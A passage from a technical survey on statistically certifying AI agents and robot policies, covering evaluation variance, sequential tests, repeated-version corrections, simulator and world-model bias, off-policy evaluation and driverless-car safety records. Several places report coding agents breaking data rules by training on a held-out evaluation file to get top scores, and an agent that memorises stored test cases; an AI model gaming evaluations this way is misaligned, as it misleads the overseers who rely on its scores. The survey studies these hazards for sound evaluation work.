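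Repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent either. *LEAF* (2026) tests language models as robot controllers on 40 tasks with three variants each. On first attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 50.0% of the 120 cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 47.5%. If the 120 outcomes were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra would be about ±9 percentage points. If the three variants of a task always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 40 independent outcomes, and the interval would be about ±15 points. *LEAF* groups the variants of each task when comparing models and finds no significant difference between these two.

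The LEAF results also show that somebody has to decide what counts as an episode, because the success rates rise to 86.7% and 82.5% when the robot gets up to three attempts. Which success rate a certificate should use depends on whether the deployed robot can retry.

The test tasks must come from the same distribution as the work the agent will do, and a benchmark is only a sample of that distribution. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models with fewer scored answers, adds a separate allowance for this sampling error. The allowance depends on the number of tasks in the benchmark, and running the agent more often on the same tasks doesn't shrink it. For a benchmark of 500 tasks and a 1% error probability, it is about 7 percentage points. This assumes that the benchmark's designers drew the tasks at random from the work the agent will do, which they rarely can.

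The work an agent does also changes after the test. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. On flights from a later year, the improved programs kept only a third of their gain over the original.

The agent must stay the same. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model, but they used the models through hosting companies, which can change the software behind a name at any time. Changing the model can greatly affect an agent's performance. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, cite a data-analysis agent whose rate of false discoveries on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78% when Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5.

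Finally, the scorer must reward what the developer wants. In the main flight-delay experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on a file reserved for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest scores, which an episode test would have counted as excellent work if its scorer did not check for rule-breaking. Removing all ten runs hardly changed the differences between agents, but it lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

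### Sequential tests on robots

After each episode on a real robot, someone has to put objects such as a towel or a carrot back in place, so robotics researchers usually run only 10 to 60 trials in each setting. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues designed STEP for this situation. It tests which of two robot policies succeeds more often. The researcher chooses the permitted probability of error and the largest number of trials they can run. Before the first trial, STEP calculates which combinations of successes and failures justify stopping at each point, spreading the permitted error evenly over the trials.

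In one experiment, a two-armed robot folded a red towel. An early version of its policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later version in 92%. STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each version to tell them apart at a 5% error probability, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. Over three simulated tasks together, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, up to 32% fewer than two earlier sequential tests, which needed 554 and 578.

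In another experiment, a robot had to put a carrot on a plate. When distracting objects were made more common, its observed success rate fell from 68% to 59%. After 100 trials in each condition, none of the sequential tests had reached a conclusion about whether the difference was real. Snyder and colleagues estimate that settling the question would take about 500 trials in each condition, roughly ten times the usual number.

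Certifying a policy takes fewer trials than comparing two policies, because the policy is compared with a fixed number. Testing a policy that succeeds 68% of the time against a required rate of 59% takes about 175 trials to leading order at a 5% error probability. Comparing it with another policy that succeeds 59% of the time takes about 340 trials of each. This advantage disappears if the required rate was estimated from a few trials of an older policy, because any error in that estimate carries over to the result.

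STEP handles only success or failure. In 2026, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, which also accepts partial credit and continuous scores. It bets as described above, with a multiplier of

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score),

where the scores lie between 0 and 1, and ξ is the size of the bet. The test adjusts ξ using past trials only. To certify a single policy, the tester replaces the old policy's score with the threshold R. If the policy's true average is R or less, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the guarantee follows as before. A second bet in the opposite direction allows the tester to fail the policy.

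The researchers applied N-SCORE to recorded results from more than 4,500 trials on hardware and 2,000 in simulation. The original evaluation of one set of five simulated tasks used 2,000 trials. N-SCORE with partial credit would have needed 598, or 70% fewer, while STEP, which could use only success or failure, would have needed 1,280. On a similar set of hardware tasks, where the original evaluation used 500 trials, N-SCORE would have needed 286 and STEP 376.

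Most of that gain came from the partial-credit scores. WSR, an older betting method named after Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, estimates the average of any bounded score. With the same partial credit, it needed 604 trials in simulation and 260 on hardware. N-SCORE did better when the policies performed similarly and their scores varied widely. But its refinements are for comparing two policies, so WSR is probably the more natural starting point for a certificate.

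Partial credit also changes what the certificate means. A robot that always stops 90% of the way through a task has an average progress of 0.9 and a success rate of zero. If customers care only about finished tasks, the developer should run the extra trials needed to test the success rate.

### How much language-model agents vary

Software agents cost less to run than robots, but their developers have often made only one attempt per task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. They combined three models with two agent programs and two settings for randomness, and ran each combination ten times. The gap between a combination's best and worst overall scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at "temperature 0", where a model should in theory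 always give the same answer.

If each of 500 episodes is an independent trial with a 35% chance of success, chance alone gives the measured success rate a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The observed standard deviations were somewhat lower, as expected when every run uses the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting an improvement of two points takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, or 4,500 episodes, and detecting an improvement of one point takes about 36 runs, or 18,000 episodes. This follows the inverse-square law, under which halving the improvement to be detected quadruples the number of episodes needed.

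They also report that one of the strongest combinations solved 63.5% of tasks on average, but only 49.1% in all five attempts. A test of the average would not distinguish it from an agent that always solved the same 63.5% of tasks, although the difference matters to a user who needs a particular task done reliably.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka provide the most detailed measurements for a developer interested in one task. They made 584 runs, including 52 of each of six agent-model pairings. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the spread between the six pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing favoured the weaker one 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that a team would need 39 to 113 runs of each agent to resolve the observed differences between agents.

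*AgentAssay* (2026) comes closest to a policy test for a language-model agent. It sets a required pass rate, runs the agent repeatedly on a scenario and returns "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". With a required rate of 85% and an observed rate of 90%, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 trials and a pass after 200. *AgentAssay* also offers Wald's sequential test. To tell a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%, it reports that a fixed-size test needs about 109 trials and Wald's test needs 52 if the true rate is 90%. It reports 34 for Wald's test if the true rate is 80%, but its own formula gives about 53, so Wald's test saves roughly half the trials in both cases.

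A developer who runs 50 trials, finds the result inconclusive, and continues to 100 and then 200 without adjusting the confidence interval for the repeated checks is more likely to reach a wrong verdict. Kueffner and colleagues found the same mistake in statistical model checking. Checking an ordinary 5% test at ten equally spaced points raises its error probability to about 19%. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) use a method from clinical trials that fixes the number of checks in advance and applies a stricter standard at each one. One of their stopping rules ends the evaluation once a model's score is confidently above or below a threshold. They don't report how many examples this rule saves, but on records of 206 vision-language models, a different rule that stopped once the score was known to within 2.5 points used 80% fewer examples than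 the full benchmark.

*CELEUS* allows unlimited looks at the results and reaches its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer scored answers than earlier methods. But it reduces only the scoring, so the developer still has to collect the model's answers to every question in the benchmark. That is valuable when people do the scoring. For an agent whose episodes take hours of computing, most of the work is in running the episodes, which the method doesn't reduce.

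An inconclusive verdict must not count as a pass, because a developer could then make release more likely by testing less. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an updated model that was slightly worse than allowed on one of 32 groups of tasks, with 512 examples per group. A rule that released the update unless a test detected harm let it through 99.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for a rule that required evidence of adequate performance on every group.

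### Testing one version after another

Developers seldom test one agent once. If a version fails, they change it and try again. Suppose 20 successive versions all lie just on the wrong side of the threshold, and each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Versions far below the threshold pass much less often, so this is close to the worst case. But a developer who keeps adjusting an agent until it passes will tend to produce versions near the threshold. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 100 harmful candidates, testing each at the 5% level released a harmful one 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% equally among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

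A developer who knows how many versions there will be can divide the permitted error equally among them. Otherwise, each new version can get a smaller share, so that the shares never add up to more than the total. Sun and colleagues make the share of version r proportional to 1/r². *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses the fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1.

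Lowering δ adds only a moderate number of episodes, because the number required grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. The table shows the leading term of that number for versions that fail on 5% of tasks, with a failure limit of 10% and a total error probability of 5%.

| Version | No correction | Equal shares for 20 versions | Shares proportional to 1/r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 179 episodes | 359 | 209 |
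| 20th | 179 | 359 | 568 |
| 100th | 179 | not covered | 760 |

Some procedures reduce this loss. Zhang and colleagues describe one in which the developer fixes the order of the candidates in advance, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first that fails to pass. This procedure can certify an unsafe candidate only if it certifies the first unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. A pass therefore uses up none of the permitted error, but a single failure ends the series. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* uses a compromise for a robot that keeps learning after release. When a new policy passes, its share of the error goes to the next test, and further shares become available over time.

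*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to ranking many robot policies. Ranking 20 policies involves comparing 190 pairs, and each time the method settles a pair, it reassigns that pair's share of the allowed error to the remaining pairs. The method was tested on more than 7,000 trials of over 20 policies. In one comparison of four policies, it needed about half as many hardware trials as dividing the error equally. With simulated data and up to 5,000 trials per policy, it ranked ten policies in 3,259 trials, compared with 5,191 for equal division. For 20 policies, both methods used around 60,000 trials and still left some pairs undecided. Testing 20 policies against one threshold is a much smaller problem because it involves only 20 comparisons.

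*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that propose edited copies of themselves and keep one if it scores sufficiently better than the current version. The test runs all the candidates through the tasks in one shared random order, so it runs the current version only once per task. It also uses scores from earlier rounds to predict the new ones. Poor predictions make the test slower but don't affect the error guarantee. In six recorded series in which a language model rewrote its own instructions, the test decided every round correctly after obtaining an average of 19.4% of the possible scores. The error probabilities of the rounds still have to add up to the total error probability, and the guarantee covers only the tasks in the table of scores.

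None of these corrections helps if the developer tests every version on the same tasks and uses the results to make the next one. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case, an agent that gets a perfect benchmark score by copying a reliable method's decisions on every stored test case but makes the wrong decision on all other data. They therefore generate new test data for every version. In their experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeatedly revised two data-analysis agents meant to keep false alarms to at most 5%. Without checks on new versions, the false alarm rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With fresh data and shrinking shares of the allowed error, the rates stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power of the best valid revisions.

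Sun and colleagues could simulate as much data as they liked, but a developer who tests agents on real work needs new tasks, and the corrections increase the number needed. With shares proportional to 1/r², testing 20 versions that each fail on 5% of tasks would use about 9,250 new tasks, while SWE-bench Verified has 500.

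## When a simulator stands in for the world

A simulator is the easiest way to get a generative model because no real environment has to be reset. PTST's guarantee then holds as stated, but only for the simulated agent. The real agent may have different transition probabilities, and δ does not account for that difference.

### From wrong probabilities to a wrong value

The simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh, converts errors in the transition probabilities into an error in value. Let p stand for the real transition probabilities and q for the simulator's, with the same fixed policy in both. The value of each state s satisfies

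V_p(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s) V_p(s′) in reality, and

V_q(s) = r(s) + γ Σ q(s′|s) V_q(s′) in the simulator.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

V_q(s) − V_p(s) = γ Σ [q(s′|s) − p(s′|s)] V_q(s′) + γ Σ p(s′|s) [V_q(s′) − V_p(s′)].

The first sum is the error from a single wrong step. The second is the difference between the two values again, now at the next state the real agent reaches. Expanding that difference in the same way, over and over, leaves one single-step error for each visit the real agent makes:

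V_q − V_p = γ Σ n(s) Σ [q(s′|s) − p(s′|s)] V_q(s′),

where n(s) is the real agent's expected discounted number of visits to state s.

A bound follows quickly. The next-state probabilities from one state form a row of the transition table. Suppose every row of the simulator is within ε of the truth, meaning that correcting it would move at most ε of probability from some next states to others. Let D be the gap between the highest and lowest state values in the simulator. Each single-step error is then at most γεD, and the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

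|V_q − V_p| ≤ γεD / (1 − γ).

The tester can calculate D from the simulator. Only ε depends on the real world.

Suppose a simulator of the running example has a fault probability of 5% and a recovery probability of 50%. The simulated value is 4.08, D is 10.76, and the bound is 96.8ε, so an error of one percentage point in every row can change the value by up to 0.97. The margin of 4.08 is safe only if every row is within about 4.2 percentage points of the truth. A better proof would not relax this limit, because if the real fault probability is 9.2% and the real recovery probability is 45.8%, both rows are wrong by 4.2 percentage points and the real value is zero.

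If the real fault probability is 10% and the recovery probability is correct, the agent's margin over the threshold also disappears. PTST would still pass the agent after about 2,700 simulated transitions, and a billion more would only confirm that the simulator's fault probability is 5%. If the real fault probability is 12%, the agent's true value is −1.48, and PTST would still pass it.

Errors in some rows matter more than errors in others because the agent makes about 9.1 discounted visits to the in-order state and only 0.9 to the fault state. The verdict would therefore hold until the simulator's recovery probability was 27 points too high, but only until its fault probability was 5 points too low.

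The simulator must be much more accurate about rare disasters, because a 5,000-point disaster cancels the margin even if its probability is only about one in 10,000 per step. A simulator built from records without any disasters may well give them a probability of zero, so the tester would never see one.

### Longer horizons

The tolerated error shrinks as γ approaches 1 because errors accumulate over more steps. The table shows this for an agent with the same transition probabilities and a fixed margin of 4.08 points.

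| Discount factor | Tolerated error per row, using the simulator's D | Tolerated error per row, using only the reward range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.2 percentage points | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.0064 |
| 0.999 | 0.035 | 0.000064 |

When the horizon becomes ten times longer, the tolerance falls about tenfold in the middle column and a hundredfold in the last. The drop is larger in the last column because the tester uses only the fact that D can't exceed the reward range divided by 1 − γ, and this limit also grows with the horizon. An agent that can get stuck in a bad state comes close to this worst case, since its D grows with the horizon too. In the running example, faults end quickly and D never rises above 11.7.

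As the horizon grows, a fixed margin of 4.08 becomes very small per step. If the developer instead fixes the required average reward per step, this agent's margin grows with the horizon, and the tolerance falls only from 4.2 to about 3.6 percentage points. Long horizons are therefore most dangerous for agents that barely meet the requirement at each step.

A developer could show that every row is accurate enough by sampling the real system. By Hoeffding's inequality, confirming both rows of the running example to within 4.2 points at δ = 0.01 takes about 1,700 real transitions from each state, or 3,400 in all. A sharper inequality would need fewer, but PTST itself needs only about 2,700 transitions. A developer who can collect that many from chosen states of the real agent could therefore run PTST on it directly, without the simulator.

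### World models that generate video

Nobody can write down a table of transition probabilities for a robot in a kitchen, so many researchers now train a world model instead. A world model is a neural network that takes recent camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy uses the generated images to choose the robot's next movements, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. Another AI model then scores the video.

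In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) evaluated eight robot policies this way. They started each simulated episode from the first images of a real one in RoboArena, a benchmark that runs policies on physical robots. The 4,186 simulated episodes took about 100 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. The policies' simulated scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard, where 1 would mean that all the points lie on a rising straight line.

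That result uses a scale from 0 to 5 with partial credit. A policy can still get 4 points if the world model breaks down while the robot is handling the right object, for instance because the object vanishes. This is fair to the policy, but the average score then doesn't estimate how often the policy succeeds. With plain success rates, the correlation drops to 0.901, or 0.876 with a different AI judge. There are also only eight policies, so by the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.901 is compatible with a true one anywhere from 0.54 to 0.98.

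Jeon and colleagues also used image editing to move the robot into places such as a spacecraft, a nuclear facility and a mine tunnel. Generative models are attractive largely because they let testers simulate dangerous sites without taking a robot there. The scores in these settings had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard, but the leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms. The result suggests that policies that do well in ordinary rooms also do well in these simulated places, but it provides no evidence about how they would do in the real ones.

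The best evidence on absolute levels comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so world models are trained on few failures. Tu and colleagues altered recorded movements, for example by making the gripper reopen too early. They had no footage of what would have happened next, so they trained their model using automatic scores for how well it followed the movements and obeyed physics. Before this training, a simulated cup stayed in mid-air after the gripper let go, but afterwards it fell.

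They then compared the model's predictions with real results for six policies on the same 90 sessions. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, and the predicted rates were off by 2.41 percentage points on average. If errors stayed that small, a simulator could certify an agent whose predicted success rate was comfortably above the threshold. But the world model received the movements that each policy had made in the real session, so the policies never had to react to generated images. Testing a new policy this way therefore requires running it on a robot first. If the policy ran inside the world model instead, a mistake in one image could change its next movement and all the images and movements that followed.

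*Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simulator's mistakes build up because each generated clip becomes part of the input for the next. In one example, a bowl dissolves into a shapeless blob within seconds. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models producing good short videos often became poor evaluators over 40 seconds. Realistic video doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either. In the *GigaWorld-1* data, models with more stable backgrounds tended to predict outcomes less well, because a completely static video has a perfectly stable background but ignores everything the robot does.

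### Simulators that make tasks too easy

Two studies from March 2026 found that robots did better in the simulator than in reality. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, on four tasks. They ran each policy from the same 20 starting arrangements in the simulator and in reality. Simulated and real scores were strongly correlated, but on three of the four tasks the policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator.

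Bardhan and colleagues tested three policies on three tasks, such as putting a banana in a box. They compared their world model with the older one it was based on. Both made the tasks easier than they really were. Their model's scores correlated at 0.822 with the real ones, and the older model's at 0.796. These figures are rough, because each real score is an average of only five runs.

This bias plausibly comes from training on successes. Tu and colleagues used a second network to read the robot's movements back from generated videos and compared them with the movements the model was supposed to show. For the strongest earlier model, the error was 0.445 on successful runs and 0.712 on failed ones. They suggest that such models drift towards futures that look like success even when the movements should lead to failure. A simulator with this bias can overestimate a policy's value, so an agent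 that falls below the threshold could be certified.

Wang and colleagues argue that the bias does not make their simulator less useful, because a policy that does much better in the simulator will probably also do better in reality. This is a good argument for using the simulator to choose between policies. Ma and colleagues define a good evaluator mainly by the correlation between simulated and real success rates. Neither criterion is enough for a threshold test, because a simulator can meet both and still give estimates that are far too high or too low.

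Suppose four agents fail on 4%, 8%, 12% and 16% of tasks in deployment, and a simulator halves every failure rate, to 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%. The simulated rates rank the agents correctly and have a correlation of 1 with the real rates. But if the limit is 10%, all four agents pass in the simulator, even though two of them exceed the limit in deployment.

A developer could try to correct for the simulator's errors by running older policies in both the simulator and the real world, fitting a line through the results and using it to predict the new agent's real score from its simulated one. This works if the same line fits the new agent, which is a large assumption for a new kind of agent and an even larger one if the developer chose the agent for its simulated score. Among many candidates, the one with the best simulated score is likely to be one whose real performance the simulator overestimates.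 Training an agent inside the simulator makes this worse, since the agent can learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

### Measuring the bias with paired trials

It is safer to measure the simulator's bias on the very agent under test. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method named SureSim:

1. Draw a large number of situations at random from those the robot should handle, each with an object and a starting position.
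2. Recreate every situation in the simulator, run the policy there and record the score.
3. Pick a small number of the situations at random and run the policy in them on the real robot too.
4. For these pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average difference estimates the simulator's bias.
5. Add this average to the mean simulated score over all the situations.
6. Calculate a confidence interval for the result with WSR, the betting method that also served as a comparison for N-SCORE.

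With n real trials and N extra simulated ones, the estimate is

(average of real − simulated score over n pairs) + (average simulated score over all n + N situations).

If the simulator overestimates performance by ten points on average, the second term will average ten points too high and the first term ten points too low. These errors cancel whatever their size, so a bad simulator makes the interval wider without making the guarantee false. The developer certifies the robot if the whole interval lies above the threshold.

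In one experiment, a robot that had learned to put a tomato on a plate was tested on other objects. In 60 paired trials, its average score was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in the simulator, so the simulated scores were 0.058 too low on average. The average over 700 extra simulated objects was 0.174. Adding 0.058 to this gives an estimated real-world average of about 0.23.

The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. Real scores in this experiment had a variance of 0.104, while the differences between paired real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.054. If only variance mattered, 60 paired trials would give as precise an estimate as about 116 ordinary ones. The actual saving was just over 25% of the hardware trials, probably because the interval has to allow for corrected scores far outside the range from 0 to 1. For a more general robot policy, where the correlation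 between paired scores was 0.59, the saving was just over 20%.

More simulation reduces the number of real trials needed only up to a point, because the uncertainty about the simulator's bias depends only on the number of real trials. For the general policy, the interval stopped shrinking after about 500 extra simulated trials. Badithela and colleagues also tried up to 50,000 by reusing simulated objects, but this hardly helped.

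In another experiment, the simulator did not help any of the SureSim variants do better than the real trials alone. The robot started only from positions where it nearly always succeeded, with an average real score of 0.983. The simulated average was close, at 0.932, but the correlation between paired scores was −0.05, so the simulated scores did not predict which of the few difficult trials would go wrong. The differences between paired scores had a variance of 0.029, about twice the 0.014 of the real scores.

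The agents a developer hopes to certify rarely fail. When scores record only success or failure and failures are rare, SureSim's correction reduces the variance only if more than about half of the simulator's failures are also failures in reality. Giving the simulated scores less weight would limit any added variance, but a simulator that doesn't predict which runs will fail helps little at any weight, and it may save no real trials even if it is accurate on average.

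SureSim's guarantee also requires the simulated situations to come from the same distribution as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and took the extra simulated objects from a public collection after removing types with no real counterpart. The general policy's simulated scores averaged 0.820 on the real objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. SureSim's estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825. The difference may be due to chance, but if the extra objects are harder, the paired trials can't show it because they don't include those objects.

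The choice of interval also matters. Badithela and colleagues compared SureSim with a method from self-driving car research that also combines real and simulated results but has no guarantee for small samples. In tests where one simulator stood in for reality, that method's intervals missed the true average more often as the number of simulated trials grew. Adding simulations could therefore give a developer a narrower but less reliable interval.

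### Testing the worst plausible model

Another approach accepts that the simulator is wrong and requires the agent to pass in every plausible version of it. A robust MDP represents these versions as a Markov decision process with a set of possible transition probability tables instead of one. The tester finds the policy's lowest value over the set and compares it with the threshold.

In the running example, the set contains every model within ε of the simulator in each row. In the worst model, the fault probability is ε higher and the recovery probability ε lower than in the simulator.

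| Allowed error per row | Lowest value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.08 | pass |
| 2 percentage points | 2.15 | pass |
| 4 | 0.21 | pass |
| 5 | −0.76 | fail |

This set of models must stay the same size however many simulated transitions the tester draws, unlike the set in PTST's stopping rule. Each row has its own limit, so the tester avoids the search that makes PTST so hard to compute.

This protection also makes some good agents fail. An agent with a fault probability of 8% has a value of 1.56 and should pass, but its margin covers an error of only 1.7 percentage points per row, so it fails if the developer allows for 2. The problem is worse when a disaster is possible. If the simulator may be wrong by two points in any direction, then in the worst model the agent hits a 5,000-point disaster on 2% of its steps, and its value falls hundreds of points below zero. To avoid this, the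 developer has to set a separate, very small limit on the probability of disaster, which requires as much clean real data as before.

The verdict also depends on who chooses ε. The developer has to pay for real measurements if ε is based on them. If ε comes from expert judgement instead, the certificate is only as reliable as that judgement, and a developer who wants to release the agent has a reason to prefer a small ε. Still, a robust test is more informative than an ordinary simulated one, because it can show how wrong the simulator would have to be to change the verdict.

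### Learning from the logs of an earlier policy

If an earlier agent is already doing the job, its logs contain real transitions, and the tester may not need a simulator. Off-policy evaluation uses these logs to estimate how a new policy would have done. In its simplest form, the tester multiplies the score of each logged episode by

w = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the logged action) / (old policy's probability of that action).

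Episodes that the new policy would have produced more often get more weight, and the average of the weighted scores is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value. The logs must include everything the old policy used to choose its actions, and the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If the new agent sometimes deletes files and the old one never did, the logs contain no data on what happens after a deletion.

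Even when the two policies overlap, long episodes are a problem. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one picks the first action 90% of the time. The mean square of the weights grows by a factor of 1.64 per step. After ten steps it is about 141, so 10,000 logged episodes are only as informative as about 71 fresh ones. With 30 steps, it takes about 2.8 million logged episodes to match one fresh one. Methods that reweight states instead of whole histories avoid this exponential growth, but they again require the tester to list the states and leave nothing out.

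Mandyam and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, add synthetic data to the logs. Like simulated trials, synthetic data may be biased, so they construct confidence intervals that account for the bias. Badithela and colleagues describe PERRY as concurrent work related to their own. Both methods use real data to correct errors in synthetic or simulated data. PERRY's real data come from a policy that has already run, which makes the method attractive in fields such as healthcare, where testing a new treatment policy on patients could harm them.

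For a language-model agent, the overlap may be very small. Each action is a piece of text, and two models rarely write exactly the same command, so the weights quickly become extreme. Grouping similar commands would help only if every command in a group had the same effect. Logs are therefore most useful for evaluating a modest update to an existing agent, and they don't exist for a new kind of agent with no predecessor.

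## What deployed systems and incident reports show

A new kind of agent has no logs before release but produces them from its first day in use. Driverless cars have the longest public record of this kind. Years before that record existed, two researchers calculated how long it would need to be.

### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate is no higher.

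Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile. The cars then complete n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, cars exactly as deadly as human drivers must have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

For disasters that have never happened, the log(1/δ)/ε rule with δ = 0.05 and ε = 1.09 in 100 million per mile requires about 275 million test miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

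The 275-million-mile requirement assumes no deaths. One death raises it to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Cars with half the human death rate have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

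Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before release.

### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

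The injury result rests on a large number of crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. If the crashes were independent and the human rate were known exactly, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 79% to 85%. If a regulator had set the threshold at half the human rate, Waymo would have met it easily.

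A bigger uncertainty is whether the human drivers are comparable, since Waymo made the comparison itself. However, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's vehicles crashed less often. Over about 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot reported in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

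Waymo's record doesn't establish whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Its 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries, which are far more common. At the rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 2.9 deaths over 270 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would therefore give just under 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower, and one death would reduce that confidence to about 79%. The human rate is also only a rough comparison, because it covers all roads and vehicles in the country, including motorcycles, while Waymo's miles come from a few metropolitan areas.

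The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who notes that it requires "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles may have been driven by a different system from today's. If only the last 50 million miles came from the current software, and none of them involved a death, they would give 42% confidence rather than 95%.

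None of this evidence was available when Waymo had to decide whether to carry passengers. By 2015, Google's test fleet, from which Waymo grew, had driven about 1.3 million miles, too few to compare its injury or death rates with those of human drivers. Waymo gathered most of the later miles, which are now evidence that its service is safe, by running that service.

### A closed lane on Route 101

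An average over many cities can hide a weak result in one of them. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). With a threshold of half the human rate, Waymo would pass overall but fail in San Francisco. If Waymo moved most of its driving there, its average would get worse even if its software didn't change.

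Rare situations are even easier to miss. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

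According to Waymo, these incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they add nothing to its count of injury crashes. That count could be low even if closures were very dangerous. Suppose one mile in 100,000 runs through a closure, and an injury crash is 100 times as likely there as on an average mile. Over 270 million miles, the fleet would drive 2,700 miles through closures and have about 0.2 injury crashes in them, out of a total of 185. The average crash rate would hardly change, and there might be no crash to investigate.

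The three cars also weren't independent trials, because cars that run the same software and meet the same closure are likely to make the same mistake. A fleet covers many miles quickly, but its failures may therefore come in clusters. A shared factor can likewise decide the outcome of every attempt in a milestone audit.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Developers of language models face a larger version of the same problem, because people send these models billions of queries and a typical safety test contains only hundreds or thousands. If a model answers 900 test queries without a failure, the log(1/δ)/ε rule excludes only failure rates above about 0.33% at δ = 0.05. A model with that failure rate would fail about 300 times in 90,000 queries.

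Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more from each query by measuring how close it came to causing a failure. A model's responses vary, so even a query that it answers safely has some probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues estimate p for every test query, either from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful text or by collecting many responses. They then extrapolate to the worst query that a larger deployment is likely to contain:

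1. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten test queries with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
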